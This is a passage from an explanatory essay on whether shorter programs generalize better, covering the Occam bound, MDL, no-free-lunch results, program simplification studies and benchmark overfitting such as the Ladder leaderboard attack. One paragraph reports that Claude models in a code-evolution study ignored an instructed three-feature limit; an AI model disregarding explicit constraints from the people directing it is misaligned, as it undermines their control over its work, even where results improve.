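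Abudy and colleagues conclude that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but in two of the six languages it replaced a perfect network with an imperfect one. For parentheses and brackets, the search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that needed about 9 more bits to describe the training data. MDL is supposed to accept those 9 bits to save 252, and the same trade favors `y%4==0` when the data cover 400 years. When the researchers allowed changes only to the weights, so that the search could not remove units or connections, the search reduced the network to 490 bits and its predictions stayed perfect.

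## Is it brevity that earns the trust, or the choice of language and candidates?

The Occam bound uses length only to count programs, so any other way of keeping the number of candidates small should work equally well. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, made this point in 1999, and it is the main objection to treating the bound as a defense of simplicity. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) recounts that Domingos distinguished two versions of the razor. One recommends simple hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself. The other recommends them because, of two hypotheses with the same error on the data, the simpler is likely to make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos accepted the first and rejected the second. He read the theorem as applying to anyone who picks a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data and is then lucky enough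 to find one that fits. The hypotheses don't have to be simple, and the theorem doesn't help in choosing them.

### A short list of very long programs

Suppose someone lists 1,000 programs, each a million characters long, before seeing any tests. By the same counting argument as before, 225 random tests are enough to be 99% sure that every program on the list with an error rate above 5% will fail at least one. The same guarantee for all programs of up to 100 bits took 1,455 tests.

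*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) gives a more extreme example. It lists all possible programs, shortest first, and keeps only those at positions m^(m^m), where m is a prime number no larger than the number of tests. With 100 tests, that leaves 25 programs. The first is at position 16, the second is at about 7.6 trillion, and the fourth is about 2.3 million bits long. The chance that any of the 25 has an error rate above 10% and still passes all 100 tests is less than 0.07%. For a program as long as the fourth, the length formula gives no limit on the error rate after 100 tests. Shalizi concludes that short programs get their guarantee because there are few of them, not because they are simple.

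Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, turned this objection into a theorem. He proved a close parallel to the 1987 result of Blumer and his co-authors for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses in a class and needs no more examples than the original. He argues that his theorem would justify a preference for complexity if the 1987 theorem justified one for simplicity.

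Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the two algorithms are not equivalent. If there is no upper limit on program length, there are no longest programs to choose. And a small set of candidates is useless unless one of them works. For example, the last 1,000 strings of 250 printable characters, in the order that computers sort them, all begin with 248 tildes, and none is a leap-year rule. The guarantee for this set is excellent, but none of its strings will pass proper tests.

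Length avoids this difficulty, because someone who keeps raising the limit will eventually reach any program that can be written down, without knowing anything about the problem. Not every measure has this property. Shalizi asks why nobody prefers the theory whose statement contains the fewest e's. One answer is that infinitely many programs contain no e, so a limit on e's would still leave infinitely many candidates. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also cite a 1990 result by Board and Pitt that for many kinds of rule, some Occam algorithm succeeds whenever fast learning is possible at all. But they regard these as practical advantages and agree with Herrmann that the theorem is not evidence that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

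### One rule in three languages

Shalizi thinks Keinath-Esmail and Louis are unfair to Herrmann on one point. The language affects which programs are simplest as well as which are most complex. For example, the full leap-year rule takes 32 characters to write out in Python, but only 18 with the standard library's `calendar.isleap(y)`. A language designed for calendar software might have a built-in command, `L(y)`, that gives the right answer for every year. It would be four characters long, two fewer than `y%4==0`, so choosing the shorter rule would give the correct one.

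| The full leap-year rule, written as | Characters | Bits, with end mark | Highest possible error after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y%4==0 and(y%100!=0 or y%400==0)` | 32 | 264 | 18.8% |
| `calendar.isleap(y)` | 18 | 152 | 11.0% |
| `L(y)` | 4 | 40 | 3.2% |

All three limits are valid, as long as each language was fixed before the tests were drawn. They differ only in how much of the rule the language already contains. Building in `L` also changes which program MDL selects. Without it, MDL with 400 years of data selected `y%4==0`, at 82 bits, over the full rule, at 264. `L(y)` takes only 40 bits and needs no corrections. But only someone who already knew the Gregorian rule would have built in `L`, so here the shortest program is right because of what the designer knew.

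The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in the mid-twentieth century. He called an object "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date. Which one seems more complicated depends on the words we start with. Grue seems more complicated to us because its definition mentions a date. But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", which is the same idea with the colors swapped, would have to define green as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so green would seem more complicated to them.

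The same construction works for leap years. Let `G(y)` agree with `L(y)` up to the year 2999 and give the opposite answer from 3000 on. In a language that has `L`, the strange rule is `L(y)^(y>2999)`, where `^` means that exactly one of the two conditions holds. In a language that has `G` instead, the true rule is `G(y)^(y>2999)`. Each rule takes four characters in one language and 13 in the other, and no test on a year before 3000 can tell them apart.

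Goodman himself appealed to history, noting that people have used "green" in many successful predictions and have never used "grue". Programmers could make a similar argument for Python, whose basic operations have proved useful for a great many problems. That is a reasonable basis for giving short Python programs some trust. But it rests on experience with Python and the problems people use it for, so it might not carry over to a newly invented language.

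### How much can a change of language matter?

A common reply to language dependence is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest program for a task in the first is longer than the shortest in the second by at most a constant. This constant is the length of a translator, a program in the first language that can run anything written in the second. Since it is the same for every task, it matters less as programs get longer.

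With short programs, though, the constant can be larger than the difference in question. Suppose the second language is Python with `L` added. Anyone can turn its programs into plain Python by putting one line at the top:

`L=lambda y:y%4==0 and(y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`

That is 44 characters including the line break, or 352 bits. The two leap-year rules originally differed by only 208 bits, so the theorem allows the change of language to reverse their order, and it does. If they had differed by more than 352 bits, their order would have stayed the same. The constant can be far larger for languages with less in common. Running Python programs in C, for example, requires a Python interpreter, and the standard one has hundreds of thousands of lines of C.

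Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite a dilemma that Neth pointed out in 2023. The choice of language is unimportant only in the ideal version of Solomonoff's method, which is uncomputable, and it matters in any approximation that people can run.

The language also affects how hard it is for a search to find a rule. Keinath-Esmail and Louis give an example from logic. Finding a rule that fits a set of examples is NP-hard if the rule must consist of three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". But every such rule can be rewritten as a list of clauses that must all hold, such as "A or C or E", and a list that fits can be found quickly. The rule above mentions six conditions, while its rewritten version has eight clauses of three conditions each, or 24 in total. So the form that a search can find quickly may be much longer than the form that is hard to find.

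### Where a short program can keep its bulk

A search that rewards brevity will favor programs that rely on code not counted in their length. For example, `calendar.isleap(y)` works only if the calendar library is loaded. If the candidate has to load it with `import calendar` on a separate line, the total is 34 characters, two more than the leap-year rule written out. If the evaluator loads the library for every candidate, the total is 18, and the library call is the shorter program. But the library function performs the same three divisibility tests as the written-out rule, so the shorter program is no simpler in what it does.

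What a measure of length leaves out also depends on its unit. A penalty on lines of code treats the lookup table of 49 leap years and `y%4==0` the same, since each fits on one line. Statisticians often count a model's adjustable constants instead, and Sterkenburg repeats a standard example of how this can fail. Suppose a rule answers "yes" to a number x whenever sin(ax) is positive. Its only constant is a, but with the right value it can reproduce an answer key of any length. For example, setting a to 101,101π gives yes, no, no, yes and no for 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Ignoring the final 1, the digits of 101,101 read from right to left are the answer key, with 0 for yes and 1 for no. Each new answer takes another digit, so a count in bits would grow with the answer key, while the count of constants stays at one.

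A program's length can leave out far more when the program calls a language model. A program that sends the year to a model and returns the reply may have a few dozen characters, but the model has billions of parameters. As with any library, people can leave the model out of the count only if its makers finished it without seeing the tests. This is easy to establish for a calendar library but much harder for a language model, whose training text may include the benchmark's questions and answers. If it does, even a very short program may be looking up the answers.

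The alternative is to count everything, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections. Their total included the bits needed to recover the labels from the network's predictions, the network's compressed parameters, and the code for its architecture and for decompression.

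### No free lunch

A broader objection is that no preference among hypotheses, whether for brevity or anything else, can work on every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, make this exact. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a simple version. Take a finite set of cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and any method that uses a sample of answered cases to predict the rest. Average its error on the unseen cases over every possible answer key, giving each key the same weight. The result is always

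average error outside the sample = 1/2

The proof also works by counting. Suppose the sample covers every year from 1901 to 2099, leaving only 2100 and 2104. Four answer keys are consistent with the sample. Whatever a method predicts, it is right about both years under one key, about one year under two keys, and about neither under the last. Averaged over the four keys, always keeping the longest passing program would therefore work as well as always keeping the shortest. The average leaves out the years in the sample because a method's ability to reproduce its training set is usually of no interest, and counting it could make the results misleading, as Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

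The theorem is compatible with the Occam bound because the bound limits the error of short programs that pass every case, and when the answers are random, there is almost never such a program. If coin tosses decided the answers to 1,000 different cases, the chance that any program of up to 100 bits would get them all right would be less than 2^−899.

Real problems don't look like coin tosses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving every answer key the same weight is not neutral. It amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the answers already seen then carry no information about the others. Goldblum and colleagues add that random data are almost never compressible. The chance of describing a random string in at least k fewer bits than it contains is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of saving 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. Yet their networks greatly compressed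 the labels of two standard image collections, even counting the networks' parameters and code, and the labels of most of the data tables they tried. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued that a preference for compressible answers would alone let one algorithm succeed on all interesting problems.

This is strong evidence that real data contain regularities that fairly short programs can capture, but much weaker evidence about which of two short programs to prefer. Encoding random answers for 400 years would take about 400 bits. Both leap-year rules take far fewer, and so does the clock chips' faulty answer key.

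### A defense of simple classes

Sterkenburg's 2024 paper accepts most of these objections but still defends a form of Occam's razor. This version applies to classes of hypotheses instead of single ones, and it measures a class's simplicity by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form sin(ax) have an infinite VC dimension because they can fit patterns of any length. The measure depends only on the answers the hypotheses give, so rewriting them in another language doesn't change it. A class of only a few programs also counts as simple, even if the programs are enormously long.

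According to a central theorem of learning theory, choosing the candidate with the fewest errors reliably finds one close to the best in its class if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the fewer tests this takes. Sterkenburg concludes that anyone who wants this guarantee should express their prior beliefs about the problem as the simplest class those beliefs allow.

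For example, someone who believes that calendar reformers work with divisibility could limit the search to rules of the form "divisible by a, and either not divisible by b or divisible by c", with all three numbers at most 1,000. There are a billion such rules, so 494 tests are enough to rule out error rates above 5% with 99% confidence. Without this assumption, the length bound requires 3,658 tests for the full leap-year rule. The class also contains `y%4==0` (when b equals c), which gets the same guarantee as the full rule because the guarantee comes from the class.

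The guarantee's usefulness depends on the beliefs behind it. If an emperor had chosen leap years at whim, every rule in the class would be poor, and the theorem would guarantee only a rule close to the best of them. Taken to its extreme, the advice to prefer simpler classes is useless, because the simplest possible class contains one hypothesis and leaves nothing to learn.

A sequel, Sterkenburg (2026), also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, is about people who know too little to choose one small class. They can divide a very large collection into a sequence of classes, give each a weight w so that the weights add up to at most 1, and choose the candidate with the lowest value of

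test error + c × √([V + ln(1/w) + ln(1/d)] / m)

where V is the VC dimension of the candidate's class, m is the number of tests, d is the acceptable chance of failure and c is a constant. Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularization. If every program forms a class of its own and shorter programs get larger weights, the penalty depends on description length alone. But Sterkenburg denies that this version justifies a preference for simple programs, because the lengths depend on the language.

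The 2026 paper mainly adds a reason to use a penalty without believing that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg proves that just choosing the candidate with the fewest errors can't provide this kind of guarantee if the whole collection has an infinite VC dimension. He also argues that the penalty is a good bet. With 100 nested classes of VC dimensions 1 to 100, the margin of error is about half what it would be without the penalty if the best hypothesis first appears in the 25th class, and 2 or 3% wider if it first appears in the last. The result also gives people a reason to go ahead when an early class produces a low error, and to reconsider the classes when the error is high or the choice comes from far down the sequence.

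Sterkenburg has not shown that a penalty is the only way to get these benefits, and he mentions that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, might work as well. Like the Occam bound, his argument covers only new cases of the same kind and does not protect against a fault in the evaluator.

### Comparing two programs

This defense does not settle which of two particular programs to choose. Sterkenburg writes that his guarantees don't even support a general rule of preferring a straight line to a quadratic curve that fits equally well, because which one to prefer depends on how someone arranged the classes beforehand.

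How programs were found can matter more than their length. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos proposed estimating a hypothesis's error from the steps the search took to reach it. The same hypothesis can then have different expected errors depending on how the search reached it, which he admits seems paradoxical. Two versions of the method made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate.

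The leap-year programs show why this can be reasonable. Suppose a colleague writes the 250-character table of leap years before seeing any tests, and it then passes 100 tests drawn at random from 1901 to 2099. With 99% confidence, its error rate over those years is at most 4.5%. Now suppose a search finds `y%4==0` by scoring candidates on the same 100 tests. The length bound allows an error rate of up to 43%. The table's bound is about ten times as tight, although the table is more than 40 times as long.

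Length is more informative when both programs come from the same search, the language and libraries were fixed beforehand, and the count includes everything else. Even then, the size of the difference matters. The two leap-year rules differ by 208 bits, which should count for very little because one added line of Python is enough to reverse their order. The lookup table is 1,952 bits longer than `y%4==0`. Reversing that order would take a language with most of the table built in, and nobody is likely to have built one before seeing the tests.

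## Do shorter programs generalize better in experiments?

Brevity could be a useful guide in practice even where the theory guarantees very little. People can favor short programs in different ways, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. They can pick the shortest of several programs that passed every test, shrink a single passing program after the search has finished, or penalize length during the search, which changes the programs it goes on to try. The clearest experiment tested shrinking.

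### Shrinking programs after the search

*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) started with 899 programs that genetic programming had written for 24 introductory programming exercises, such as finding a median. All 899 passed every training case. When run on a separate set of cases of the same kind, 586 passed every case and 313 failed at least one. In this and the other experiments in this section, the new cases are scored in the same way as the training cases, so they can't reveal whether a program exploits a flaw in the evaluator.

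The programs are written in Push, a language designed for evolution, in which any sequence of instructions will run, so a program still runs after pieces are deleted. The procedure removes one or a few pieces at random, runs the shorter program on the training cases, and keeps the deletion only if every result stays the same. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes about as much computation as ten generations of a search with 1,000 programs. Helmuth and colleagues tried five versions of the procedure, 100 times each, on every program. Average program size fell by at least half on most problems.

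| | Fail fresh tests after shrinking | Pass fresh tests after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Original program failed fresh tests | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Original program passed fresh tests | 3,735 | 289,265 |

Shrinking the programs raised the share that generalized from 65% to 76%. It fixed about 34% of the programs that had failed to generalize and broke about 1.3% of those that had generalized. If those two rates stayed the same elsewhere, shrinking would break more programs than it fixed only where over 96% of the programs already generalized.

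The table has about 449,000 entries, but they are much weaker evidence than that many independent results would be, because each original program appears about 500 times and four of the 24 problems supplied 390 of the 899 programs. It is safer to count each problem once, as Helmuth and colleagues did when they ranked the five procedures and the unchanged programs on every problem, from 1 for the highest share that generalized to 6 for the lowest. The unchanged programs had an average rank of 4.96, and all five procedures did significantly better.

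Deleting code can improve generalization only if it changes the program's output on untested inputs. Suppose a search for a program that identifies leap years uses a random sample of the years from 1901 to 2099 and returns `y%4==0 or y==1953`. If 1953 isn't in the sample, the program passes every test but is wrong about 1953. Deleting `or y==1953` corrects the program without changing any tested answer. If the search had instead returned `y%4==0 and y==y`, deleting `and y==y` would make the program shorter but no more accurate, because `y==y` is always true. Helmuth and colleagues make the same point about earlier work, most of which simplified programs by algebra. Algebra can't change a program's output on any input, so it can't improve generalization.

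The improvement therefore came from changing what the programs did on untested inputs. Deleting code that has no effect on the tests makes sense if that code is more likely to be harmful than useful, and on these problems it worked very well. It can also make a program worse, as it would if someone applied it to the full leap-year rule using only tests from 1901 to 2099. On the Double Letters problem, one of the six original programs generalized, but only 37 of that program's 100 shrunken versions did under one procedure and 45 under another.

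Procedures that shrank programs more did not clearly improve generalization more. Of the five procedures, the one that produced the smallest programs had the worst average rank on generalization, at 3.67. The best, at 2.73, could also restore code it had deleted and replace instructions with ones that do nothing, which can change a program's behavior without making it shorter. The differences in generalization among the five were not statistically significant, and some of the difference in size was probably just parentheses, which only one procedure could remove separately.

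### Keeping programs short during the search

Researchers in genetic programming worried about length long before this experiment, because their programs tend to grow. They call this growth bloat when it doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in the score. A common remedy is parsimony pressure, which favors shorter programs during the search, for example by subtracting a penalty for each instruction or by using length to break ties.

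Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming*, report that eliminating bloat doesn't necessarily eliminate overfitting, and vice versa. They add that this seems to contradict the minimum description length principle. Their result also suggests that bloat doesn't consist mostly of memorized answers, since controlling it should then reduce overfitting too.

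One explanation is that programs can grow without memorizing anything. *Reassembling Operator Equalisation* (Silva, 2011) describes a theory that attributes this growth to how genetic programming combines programs. Suppose two programs with ten pieces each swap parts, leaving one with three pieces and the other with 17. The average length is still ten, but a program with three pieces is usually too small to do anything useful. Selection therefore tends to discard it and keep the longer one, which raises the average. This can happen generation after generation, whether or not the extra code fits quirks of the test cases.

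If the extra code does nothing, the conflict with MDL is also less serious than it looks. Removing that code improves the MDL score but changes no predictions, so it can't affect overfitting. Controlling length alone also differs from MDL because MDL penalizes errors too.

Silva's own experiments controlled length with a more elaborate method, operator equalisation. It sorts programs into bins by length and gives more places to lengths whose programs have been scoring well. A program too long for any existing bin is accepted only if it has the best score so far. The task was to predict how much of a drug taken by mouth reaches the bloodstream, using 241 measurements of each of 260 molecules, with 30% of the molecules held out in each run. Silva compared 16 search methods and included the held-out results to show that none of the modified methods generalized too badly to be usable. This is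 reassuring for someone who wants a short formula, but it doesn't show that shorter formulas generalize better.

Length may be the wrong thing to measure, since a short formula can have a very jagged graph, as the sin(ax) rule does. Vanneschi and his co-authors therefore proposed measuring how complicated a program's behavior is rather than its code, and called their first results encouraging. A year later, *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011) tested two such measures on fitting formulas to numerical data, one based on how sharply the graph bends and the other on how irregular it is. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, though the irregularity measure might help in extreme cases.

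Helmuth and colleagues knew of these contrary results but doubted that they apply to their own work. The earlier studies mostly used programs in the form of trees, which are especially prone to bloat, and Push programs don't show the same tendency to grow. The tasks also differ, since a programming exercise has an exact answer that a small program can often express, while there may be no short formula that predicts how a drug is absorbed. Helmuth and colleagues say the correlation they found between size and generalization may be partly due to the kind of problem they chose.

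### A richer language gives more ways to be wrong

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) varied the language instead of penalizing length. They studied tools that search for an expression meeting a logical specification. The tool proposes an expression that fits all the examples so far, and a checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, which the tool adds to the examples for the next round. The checker therefore rejects an expression that fits the examples only by accident, and the tool needs another round.

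Padhi and colleagues gave five tools the same 180 problems in six languages. The simplest language could only test whether whole numbers were equal, and each of the others added operations, ending with division and remainders. As the languages grew, every tool failed on some problems that it had solved within the 30-minute limit using a simpler language. For example, when the researchers added multiplication by a constant, one tool, CVC4, failed on 21 problems it had previously solved.

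A richer language also takes longer to search, which could explain the failures without any overfitting. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds another tool, LoopInvGen, used to solve the same problem in two languages. It was slower with the richer language in 65% of the comparisons. In about two thirds of those cases, the number of rounds didn't change, so the delay came mainly from the larger search. In another 27%, the tool needed more rounds because it had proposed more expressions that fitted the examples but were wrong, so overfitting contributed to the delay.

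For example, one problem was to find a condition that stays true throughout a short loop and proves that the loop ends with the right value. LoopInvGen found the same condition in two of the languages, but it needed 57 rounds in the simpler one and 88 in the richest. In the richest language, it also generated conditions such as "y = 1, or y = 0, or m < 1, or x²y > 1", which seem unlikely to hold up on new examples. The correct condition was equally long in both languages, but the richest language allowed more wrong ones. However, the simplest of the six languages could not express a solution, so LoopInvGen failed there.

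Padhi and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid this trade-off entirely. The 199 years from 1901 to 2099 illustrate why. An example consists of a year and its answer, and there are 158,007 possible lists of at most two examples, if order matters and no year appears twice. A learner that doesn't use randomness produces one rule for each list, so it can produce at most 158,007 different rules. If the language can express more rules than that, the learner can't find at least one of them from two or fewer examples. Allowing more examples raises the limit, but a rich enough language always exceeds it.

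This result is consistent with the argument that the guarantee for short programs comes from how few of them there are. It also suggests trying the simpler languages alongside the richer ones as an alternative to penalizing length. Padhi and colleagues built a version of LoopInvGen that alternates between languages. It was on average five times as fast as the winner of a 2018 competition and solved two problems that no entrant had solved.

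### Hard problems produce long programs and failures

*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs written by a language model were much shorter on average when they generalized than when they only fit the examples. The paper's code-evolution system, DIO-Agent, has to work out a rule from eight examples of inputs and outputs, then pass 15 hidden cases of the same kind. On the 115 tasks that did not involve images, 73 of the final programs passed all the hidden cases. Of the 42 that failed, 36 had a perfect score on the examples. Those 36 programs averaged 833.9 characters, while the successful ones averaged 249.8.

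With only eight examples, the Occam bound gives no useful guarantee for programs this long, so the theorem can't explain the difference. Memorization probably accounts for part of it. The system starts with the easier examples and introduces harder ones in stages, and Dong and colleagues describe failing programs that grew at each stage by adding special cases.

But the comparison is between programs for different tasks, and programs for harder tasks tend to be both longer and less likely to generalize. Suppose a search produces 100 leap-year programs that average ten characters, and 95 generalize. For the date of Easter, which follows a much more complicated rule, it produces 100 programs that average 300 characters, and 30 generalize. Even if length makes no difference among the programs for either task, combining all 200 makes short programs look about three times as reliable as long ones.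 Picking the shortest of ten Easter programs would then not improve the chance of getting one that generalizes.

Problem difficulty can't explain the main result of Helmuth and colleagues, because they compared each program with shrunken versions of itself. They also found that, among the shrunken versions of failing programs, those with fewer than about 25 pieces were much more likely to generalize than larger ones. Difficulty could explain much of this second result, because it combines all 24 problems, and the five problems with the worst generalization were among those whose programs stayed largest. Helmuth and colleagues describe the relationship as "a correlation, if not causation".

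Dong and colleagues divide the 36 failures by type of task, and the lengths vary a great deal.

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed the examples but failed hidden cases | Average length of those failures, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 15 | 9 | 1,092 |
| Core | 12 | 6 | 807 |
| Geometry | 18 | 7 | 247 |
| Extra | 35 | 11 | 759 |
| Bits and parity | 13 | 2 | 2,268 |
| Sequences | 18 | 1 | 743 |
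| Newton | 4 | 0 | – |

The seven geometry failures averaged 247 characters, slightly less than the average for successful programs across all tasks. Using length as a warning sign would have caught many of the arithmetic failures but probably few of the geometry failures.

Dong and colleagues did adjust for difficulty in a related analysis of 804 runs, using the results of other methods to estimate how hard each task was. They looked at whether the best program became more or less complex as the examples accumulated. Programs that kept getting simpler succeeded 91% of the time, about 21 percentage points more than the difficulty of their tasks would predict. Those that kept getting more complex succeeded 24% of the time, 23 points less than predicted. Programs whose complexity stayed about the same succeeded 69% of the time, which is fairly high but still about 3 points less than predicted.

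These figures are better evidence than the average lengths, but they concern a program's history. If one 500-character program began at 900 characters and another began at 100, the first is more likely to generalize. This fits Domingos's proposal to judge a hypothesis partly by the steps that led to it. It is also a practical reason to keep a record of the search instead of only its final program.

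DIO-Agent favored simplicity during the search as well. Its score included separate penalties for complexity and for copying the examples into the code. It also instructed the language model to try constants before conditions, and conditions before loops. Without those instructions, the average result fell from 58.6% to 53.8%. But that average gives equal weight to four groups of very different sizes. Outside the image tasks, the drop amounts to two geometry problems and one algorithm problem out of 115, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of the comparisons removed only the complexity penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

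### When longer programs did better

Another code-evolution project found the opposite relationship. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that detect false statements by measuring how uncertain a language model is about them. The programs use numbers the model computes while processing a statement, such as the probability it gives each word. The search scored candidates on one question-and-answer collection, PopQA. The researchers then tested the best ones on held-out PopQA statements and on eight other collections, which contained different kinds of statements.

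The instructions included the limit "Use up to 3 features" to keep the programs simple. A feature is one quantity calculated from the model's numbers. The open model gpt-oss-120B stayed within the limit, but Anthropic's Claude models consistently exceeded it. Their programs had 10 to 30 features and generalized better. The best program had 36 features, each with its own weight, and no single feature dominated.

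That doesn't prove that the extra features were responsible. Different language models wrote the simple and the complex programs, and the Claude models' programs may just have been based on better ideas. Comparing programs written by the same model avoids this problem. When Seleznyov and colleagues compared the number of lines with performance on held-out PopQA statements, longer programs consistently tended to do better for only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other four, including Opus 4.6, a newer version of Opus 4.5, showed no consistent relationship. Other measures of complexity, such as the number of operations, gave the same pattern.

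So the answer depended on which model did the searching, and the researchers did not find shorter programs to be reliably better in any of the six cases. They suggest that a language model's existing knowledge keeps it from proposing complicated programs that would overfit. In terms of the Occam bound, the model would be proposing candidates from a much smaller set than their length implies. The researchers have not tested this conjecture.

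A less surprising explanation may be that combining many weakly predictive features can help when there are enough examples to weight them properly. Seleznyov and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen false statement as more uncertain than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing scores 0.5. The 36-feature program scored 0.84 on the PopQA training statements and 0.83 on the held-out ones. When they kept its features but chose new weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the scores were 0.86 and 0.84. Thirty-six weights are evidently not enough to memorize this training set. A limit of three features would have discarded most of the useful features when there was very little overfitting to prevent.

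## Can a short description show that a search did not overfit its benchmark?

Seleznyov and colleagues could check their programs on fresh statements, but fresh data isn't always available. Thousands of researchers may spend years comparing their methods on the same benchmark, a standard set of test cases. An automated search can do much the same in a day by scoring hundreds of candidates on one validation set, data held out from training to compare candidates. Either way, whoever proposes the next candidate already knows how the earlier ones scored. The winner is often a neural network with millions of weights, so a bound based on its length is useless. But the recipe for training it may be very short, and the Occam bound can apply to the recipe instead.

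### How scores give away the answers

When people fix their hypotheses in advance, the number of test cases they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that when people choose each hypothesis after seeing the scores of earlier ones, the number of test cases must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

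*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that lets someone who knows nothing about the subject score above chance in a prediction competition. Entrants submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the half or so that score above 50% by luck, and then answers each question the way most of those lists do. Each kept list is right very slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 leaderboard questions and 1,000 random lists, the vote gets about 61% of the questions right. On any other questions, it is right about half the time.

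People can overfit a held-out set without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Every example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could beat 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst used the held-out set only to double-check individual measurements, keeping those that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. The analyst then combined the 500 measurements with the strongest correlations into one classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set.

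The same paper offers a remedy based on description length. If everything the analyst has learned from the held-out set fits into k bits, the bound has to cover at most 2^k hypotheses at the next step. The counting argument behind the Occam bound then works as before, so keeping the feedback short reduces the risk of overfitting for the same reason that keeping a program short does.

Blum and Hardt's ladder mechanism keeps the feedback short by showing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many entries someone submits. A list of those improvements and when they happened therefore describes all the feedback. The ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of entries, while an ordinary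 leaderboard's grows with the square root of the number of entries. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 entries, the ladder ranked the leading entries almost exactly as the original leaderboard had. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the ladder that allows severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the sample is small.

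### The old benchmarks held up

In theory, years of reuse could have made the standard benchmarks worthless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked two of the most heavily used, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both test whether a program can name what is in a picture. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

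The pattern across models doesn't fit overfitting, even though the drop in accuracy looks like it. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so they should have lost more of their advantage on the new one, but the ranking hardly changed and the gains grew. From AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, to the best model in the study, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, had reported similar evidence.

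Competitions have produced clear cases of overfitting. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), one team in a contest to detect Higgs bosons adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its score on the public leaderboard. It led that leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking, which used separate data. Such cases seem unusual, however. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that compared scores on reused and fresh data and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

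Research agents, language models that write and run experiments on their own, may be similar. Earlier work found that the share of runs that won a medal in old Kaggle competitions would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points if an agent's final submission were chosen by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) fixed the data splits, hid the validation labels and chose the final submission using data that the search had never used. Its agents kept improving from 24 hours to 72. *AIRA2* attributes the earlier results to noisy evaluation, not to memorized data.

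Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a benchmark does so little harm because researchers who look only at whether a new model clearly beats the old best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm. Another possible reason is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few lines.

### An expert who slept through the research

Arora and Zhang turned this second idea into a calculation. They imagine a referee who knows everything known about the field when the test set was created, but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the smallest number of bits that would let this referee train a model with the same performance.

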